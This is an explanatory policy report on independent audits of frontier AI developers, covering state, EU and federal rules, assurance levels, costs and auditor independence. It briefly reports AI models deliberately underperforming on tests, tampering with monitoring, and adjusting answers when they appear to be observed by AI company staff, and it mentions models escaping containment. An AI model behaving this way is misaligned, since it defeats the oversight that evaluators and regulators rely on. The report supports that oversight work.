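The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed 2028, but legislators brought the date forward. The auditor would have reported on the steps a developer took to comply and on any breaches. The developer would have had to publish the report with redactions, and the state's attorney general could have requested the full text.

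This audit would have gone further than the compliance reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised, because the auditor would have applied the law and not just the company's own framework. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Although "unreasonable" is a vague standard, an auditor checking compliance with that rule would have had to form some view of the risk as well as check the paperwork.

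Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection didn't address whether audits were a good idea. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended them. In its final report, quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the group called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

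### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

California's next attempt was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which became law on 29 September 2025. The July 2025 draft still required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030, but legislators cut that clause before passing the bill in September.

The law leaves two duties that concern outsiders, both for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) paraphrases the last item as the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)".

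The law requires developers to describe any outside assessment, but does not require them to obtain one. Suppose one developer gives an independent laboratory six weeks with a version of its model that has no safeguards, a second gives a laboratory two days with the public product, and both report what they did. A third writes, "No third party took part in our assessment of this model." All three have met the duty. The third would break the law only if its statement were false or it had promised something else in its framework.

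The most important part of SB 53 for voluntary promises is its requirement that large developers comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company writes that an outside laboratory "will" test every new model for biological risk and then skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Before 2026, the company would have risked only embarrassment. But the law doesn't set a minimum for what a company must promise about outside review, and a company that makes a firm promise takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the Californian and European rules, says only that the company "may" seek outside input, so the attorney general would have little to enforce.

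Disclosure still lets customers, insurers and journalists compare what developers report about outside testing, and companies can no longer leave the subject out. The information is also public, whereas the EU's AI Act mostly sends comparable material to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. And a disclosure rule doesn't depend on a supply of qualified auditors. But readers have only the developer's own summary of what the outsiders did.

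### How New York's audit clause disappeared

New York's RAISE Act lost its third-party audit requirement in stages. According to MultiState, the bill as introduced would have made large developers retain third-party auditors to verify compliance and send yearly reports to the attorney general. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required an annual safety review, which developers could conduct themselves. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

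Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed what City & State (2025) described as a complete rewrite of the bill. Legislative leaders strengthened her proposal somewhat, and she signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would largely align it with California's wording. The state senate passed those amendments 58 to 1, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendments also reduced the penalties.

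The amended act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model, and that developers earning $500 million or more a year have further duties. The act does not require any of them to hire an auditor. New York began with an outside compliance review, replaced it with a review by the company, and finally settled on requiring disclosure.

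*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found the same tendency more widely. The most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. A law that copies existing practice can stop companies from doing less than they do now, but it won't require an audit that none of them has had.

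### Illinois and the first compulsory audit

Illinois broke this pattern a few weeks later, in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act is otherwise modelled on the Californian and New York laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

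The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for companies of this size, though a developer publicly found to have refused an audit might lose more in business than in fines.

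Anthropic has promised a similar review since 2024 but has published no evidence that it happened. The audit would be a new obligation for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose current frameworks promise no outside audit of compliance. But like any compliance review, the audit need not judge whether a framework is adequate.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, but lets them test the models internally. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a more specific Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act. The code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological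 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, signatories agree to test the model themselves and, except in two cases, to have independent evaluators test it too. The evaluators need expertise in the subject, skill in testing models and adequate security.

- **A similarly safe model.** The developer can skip the outside test for a particular risk if the new model is at least as safe, in that respect, as a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It must foresee no materially different route to harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on short, up-to-date tests. And the developer must know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would raise the risk.
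- **No qualified evaluator.** The developer can also go ahead if it started looking early and failed to appoint anyone suitable. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A signatory that uses either exception must justify doing so in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This improves on OpenAI's "when available and feasible" wording, which left the company to judge privately whether a suitable tester existed. But the public may see only a summary of the report.

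The code's signatories should also support research after a model's release by giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning from either. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

The role of outside evaluators shrank as the code was drafted. The third draft, from March 2025, called for independent external assessment of the systemic risks, including tests of the model, but the final text calls only for the tests. Under the draft, an outsider might have judged whether the developer's overall conclusion about a risk was justified, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. The final code leaves the developer to interpret the outsider's test results, even worrying ones.

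Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Meta must still comply with the act, but has to show its compliance by other means.

The Commission's powers to enforce these parts of the act took effect on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

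The Commission enforces the act, not the code, so skipping an outside test is not by itself an offence. A company that skipped one would lose its easiest way of showing compliance and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own tests were good enough. The office's power to send in its own experts may matter more than the code, since it doesn't depend on the developer's consent or choice of evaluator.

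### A new model under the two exceptions

Suppose a signatory released Model A in March, after outsiders had tested it for every risk, and plans to release Model B in September. On the company's short tests, Model B scores 52% for biology, down from Model A's 54%, and 61% for cyberattacks, up from 40%.

The company foresees no new way for Model B to help someone make a weapon, and knows of no relevant change in its design or safeguards. It can therefore treat Model B as similarly safe for biology and skip the outside biology test. It can't do this for cyberattacks because the score has risen. In June, it therefore opens a public call for evaluators for 20 business days.

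If a qualified firm applies and is free in August, that firm should test Model B. If the only suitable firms are busy until November, the company could argue that it has failed to appoint anyone. It would then add a margin for uncertainty to its own cyber results, explain the situation to the AI Office, and release Model B in September without an outside test for cyberattacks.

Both decisions depend on things the company controls. The biology exception is only as reliable as the short test. The cyber exception depends on the timetable, because a company that allows evaluators two weeks in August will find fewer of them than one that allows three months. The AI Office could challenge either decision, though possibly only after the release, and it would need enough technical staff to notice the problem.

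### The FRONTIER Act

The June 2026 federal executive order created only a voluntary scheme for government access. Safety advocates prefer the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would require two outside checks, one of compliance and one of adequacy.

The first is a yearly compliance audit for developers that, over the previous three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own framework, describe any material departures from it, and assess the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, though the developer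 could ban copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The second check would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework, governance and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Its review would include models that the company uses only internally. None of the voluntary promises by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind provides for checks this extensive.

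A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the verifier a reason to be strict that most auditors paid by their clients lack. It might also lead verifiers to protect themselves by recommending far more changes than the risk justifies.

The bill's definition of "good enough" is harder to defend. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer might expect its next model to speed up medical research by years, and a verifier would have to weigh that benefit against a small chance of a pandemic. Experts could disagree widely about the size of both the benefit and the risk.

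The adequacy check would also start slowly. Developers would have to retain a verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first such verifier were licensed that December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. The duty would never begin if no organisation qualified for a licence.

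A June 2026 discussion draft would have had licensed verifiers check both compliance and adequacy at all large developers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The July bill reserves these verifiers for the very largest developers, which makes some sense while qualified verifiers are scarce.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on these subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. Illinois' audit requirement could therefore end before the first audit took place, though the federal compliance audit would be due within a year of the bill becoming law.

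### Anthropic's rival draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It too would require outside evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models. They would not need a licence and could certify their own qualifications.

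| | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER adequacy assessment | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | An outside party with auditing skill and access to AI safety expertise | A verifier with a government licence | An evaluator that registers and certifies itself |
| What they judge | Whether the developer followed its framework | Whether the protections are adequate | The developer's practices and models, for catastrophic risk |
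| How often | Yearly | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Periodically |
| Safeguards on payment | The fee can't depend on the result | Licensing rules must cover funding and conflicts of interest | The fee can't depend on the result |
| If danger is imminent | No special procedure | The verifier tells the government within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department may restrict the model | The evaluator tells the government within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department must ask a court to block the model |

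Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. A rule against paying for a good result would not prevent this, because a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator and drop a strict one the following year. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so fixing this would take another act of Congress.

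The two bills also differ on what follows a bad finding. Under FRONTIER, the commerce secretary could suspend a model with a provisional 45-day order and would have to justify it afterwards if the developer asked for a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would give no special weight to the evaluator's opinion. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

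Anthropic understandably wants a court involved, after the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June. But FRONTIER partly addresses this concern, because its emergency orders require a written finding, expire unless renewed, and can be appealed in court. Anthropic's draft is stronger than FRONTIER in a few places, and Hashim praises its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

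In June Anthropic had proposed compulsory independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company described the draft as putting those proposals into legal form. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He also suggested later proposals would address some other complaints, but a clearer clause on state laws would not address the lack of licensing.

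Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. FRONTIER was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached a vote of the full House. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September. If FRONTIER does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

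## What would a full audit of a frontier developer involve?

A full audit would examine a developer's records, staff and computers as well as its models, and would formally conclude whether the company's safety claims are true. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have completed one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested that suitable auditors or procedures are lacking. They are right about the most demanding audits, but existing firms could already carry out a basic audit or a compliance review.

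### Why auditors would examine the whole company

The most detailed plan is by Brundage and colleagues (January 2026). They call for "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices. The plan covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

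Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together, because an auditor who looks at only one model can assess it correctly and still misjudge the risk. The company may run a customised version with weaker safeguards for one client, loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public product well but leave the servers that hold the weights exposed. Large training runs use a great deal of computing power, so good records of hardware use could reveal a run that nobody had mentioned.

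Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in whether the idea is adopted. But they are also among the few people who have tried anything like such an audit.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Auditors get more access at each higher level. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

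| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors could use | What they could conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters off and reasoning visible, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Their own tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and practices that differ from the documents |
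| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months, $1 million or more | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in records they didn't sample, and hidden training runs |
| High (AAL-3) | Several years, several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, computing records, any employee or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
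| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it wants to cheat | Evasion methods that the system's designers had never thought of |

At the limited level, auditors mostly rely on the company's claims about what they can't test. At the two lower levels, they may catch mistakes but would probably not catch fraud. The very high level is for cases where even a small deception would be intolerable, such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

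The authors recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier developers and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered limited audits already feasible and counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first, though they acknowledged that some other professions would not call such a light check an audit. They expected moderate audits to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in methods and in protecting secrets. They thought high assurance might follow in early 2027 and very high assurance late that year, but were unsure about both.

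### Auditing a claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is below its biology threshold, meaning the model would not give a novice meaningful help in making a known pathogen. The model scored 58% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and staff had decided beforehand that 65% would count as reaching the threshold. The access and methods that Brundage and colleagues describe, though not a checklist for this claim, imply that an audit would involve roughly the following.

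| Question | Limited assurance | High assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Put private biology questions to it with the filters off, and spend some days trying to draw out more | Also train it further on the task, and study its inner workings for signs that it is underperforming on purpose |
| Did staff run their test properly? | Read the summary and question the staff responsible | Rerun the test, read the raw transcripts and look for discarded runs |
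| Had the model seen the questions in training? | Accept a written assurance | Search the training data |
| Why is the limit 65%? | Read whatever explanation the company provides | Read the threat model and earlier drafts, and interview the biologists who chose the figure |
| Who approved the conclusion? | Look at an organisation chart | Read the minutes and messages, and follow the decision as it happens |
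| Is this the model that customers get? | Take the company's word | Compare the two, and monitor for later changes |
| Does the company have a more dangerous model? | Outside the scope | Check computing records for versions that nobody mentioned |

Suppose the developer has also trained a version for a pharmaceutical client, and this version would score 71%. The limited auditor never learns of it and, after three weeks, truthfully reports finding no evidence that the new model gives novices meaningful help. Readers may wrongly conclude that the company has no model above the threshold. The high-assurance auditor should find the second version in the computing records and test it.

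Even with deeper access, auditors could disagree about what counts as "meaningful help", and the model might behave differently during an audit. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models adapt to the person they appear to be talking to, giving more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at an AI company (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The effect was small on average, but it no longer shows in newer models' written reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

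### Lessons from older industries

Many industries accepted strict outside checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from other fields and hope AI companies will accept such checks sooner.

- In aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.
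- Security testers find weaknesses by attacking a system creatively and combining small flaws, which a fixed checklist would miss.
- In the food industry, China's 2008 contaminated milk scandal damaged trust in other producers for years, so careful companies have a reason to want careless ones audited too.
- Financial auditors routinely examine very sensitive records. But the public often thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise much less.

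Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. If they do, a limited audit could easily do harm by reassuring people about risks that the auditor never examined. Stating the assurance level in the audit report would help, as long as companies also include it in their press releases.

### What a compliance review would take

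A company that only wants to show that it followed its own framework needs a much smaller review. Homewood and colleagues considered six kinds of firm for this work: the accounting and evaluation firms that they suggest pairing, consultancies, law firms, security auditors, and specialist AI auditors such as BABL AI, which mostly check products built on other companies' models. None was strong in every respect. Law firms, for example, are good at interviewing staff and can sometimes keep their findings legally privileged, but privilege makes it easier for a company to hide a bad result.

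A full audit could draw evidence from the company's board, executives, staff, and computer systems. Suppose a framework says that the board must see a capability report before each release. A reviewer could read the board's minutes, check the emails in which executives approved the release, interview the staff who prepared the report, and compare the report's date with the system logs that show when the model went live. The logs could reveal that customers were already using the model when the board discussed the report, which the minutes alone might not show.

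Vague promises are harder to check, so Homewood and colleagues suggest turning them into specific controls. A promise to keep a safety case accurate after release might become "two named employees monitor it" and "staff review the threat model every quarter". The reviewer can then mark each control as met or not met. But writing the controls takes work, and somebody has to make sure they achieve the original aim.

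Staff may also withhold information from auditors because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on a successful launch. Anonymous surveys and private interviews would help. Some staff may follow the rules only when the yearly review is due. A review before each major release would make them most careful when it matters most, though companies would probably resist the delay.

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues judged that leading companies could already manage either the minimalist version or a middle one for their first review. In the middle version, an accounting firm and an evaluation firm examine procedures and interview staff every year. The company publishes the overall result, shares a summary with governments and major customers, and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it has fixed failures in a few key areas. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a poor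 explanation for why no result from Anthropic's promised review has been published.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certify

AI developers already undergo regular audits of their information security. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant reports on a company's controls for protecting data and systems. The fuller version also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside bodies certify companies that meet it. Anthropic holds an ISO 27001 certificate, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security.

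These are real audits, in which outside examiners check non-public evidence against a stated standard. They show that AI companies can let outsiders inspect sensitive systems. But the public may learn little from them, because companies usually advertise the certificate and share the detailed report only under a nondisclosure agreement.

But the examiners assess how well the company protects its information, not what its models can do. They might confirm that only twelve people can copy the weights and that the company removes their access when they leave. The company would still pass if the same model were teaching paying customers how to make a pathogen. Even to judge protection against theft, readers need to know the examination's scope, because an examination of the systems that hold customer data may not cover the research computers where staff train new models.

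Auditors are starting to add tests of AI itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Businesses that buy AI agents may find this useful, but certifying an agent is very different from judging whether the model behind it could help someone make a weapon.

### Leaks, cost and delay

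Auditors could leak or misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later exploited it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce this risk by showing each auditor only part of the material. OpenAI and Anthropic already let a few evaluators work inside their offices, so they evidently consider the risk manageable.

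Better technology might eventually let auditors check a model without seeing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at a meeting in May.

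Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. A company at the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for compliance audits spends about $333 million a year on AI. A $5 million audit would add 1.5% to that, and a limited one would add less than 0.2%. Staff time may be a bigger burden, since senior researchers would have to answer questions and lawyers would have to check documents. Some of these burdens are the same whatever a company's size, which is a good reason to exempt small developers or ask less of them.

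Delay is a more serious problem, because a moderate audit takes months and a developer may release several models in that time. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of the company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. A release would then need only a short check to add to the work already done. They also want an audit's conclusion to expire when the facts behind it change. But much of the monitoring software does not exist yet, and nobody has agreed how big a change should trigger a new review.

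### Who is qualified, and who would pay?

Few people understand both frontier models and auditing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. If he is right, a single firm could rarely do the job. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in biosecurity, and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also suggest training academics, who have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the income.

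Many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such shares but let other team members own them if they disclose it. Under this compromise, a company criticized in an audit, or one of its rivals, could reasonably question the result.

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, which creates another conflict of interest because the auditor may go easy on the company to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who rely on a few large clients. Other professions often limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. A somewhat higher limit may be unavoidable for AI auditors because there are so few frontier developers, but Anthropic's rule for reviewers of its risk reports is far looser.

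The best solution is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues require outside funding at the high level and wanted progress on alternatives to developer funding by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposed in September that a new body accredit and fund evaluators. That body would still need a source of funding, and developers would have to accept the evaluators it sent.

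Auditors who work inside a company can lose their independence. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who get a desk and join staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could rotate auditors, and a second team could check their work from outside, but both measures would require more experts, who are scarce.

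### What standard would auditors apply?

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no criteria for auditing frontier AI that are both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Companies' own frameworks are often too vague to be a good substitute. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks 0% for involving internal auditors, who could at least have prepared the evidence outsiders would need.

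This is the strongest argument for waiting, but it applies mainly to judging whether safety measures are adequate. An auditor can check today whether a company reported its test results accurately or sent a report to its board, without agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Such audits would also show which commitments are too vague to check. If everyone waits for a complete standard, the people writing it will have no past audits to learn from.

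A bad standard could be worse than none if companies learn to satisfy the checklist and ignore the danger. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee accounting firms. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw the credentials of those who fell short. Policymakers would have to set it up, which could take years.

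Even a good audit may not change what a company does. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A company could publish an honest account of its failures and carry on as before. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies decide in advance which actions they will delay after a bad result.

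### AVERI, pilot audits and the White House accord

Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026 to promote independent audits (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reported that the non-profit had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Without a legal requirement for audits, AVERI hopes that insurers and business customers will demand them.

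AVERI is mainly a think tank. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that it planned pilot audits that would take the field "from 0 to 1", but was not exactly trying to be the auditor. In an April interview for Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* (2026), he was still arguing for auditing organisations instead of individual models. AVERI does not appear to have published a completed pilot by early December.

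The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the access that moderate assurance requires, such as internal records and conversations with staff. But each team is looking into specific questions, and neither company has announced an audit of the whole organisation.

Political pressure for audits grew in the autumn. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers audits, internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

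Desai objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to do a narrow assessment and still claim to have met its commitment. The objection is sound, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

The six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Their dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so they may choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors will apply.
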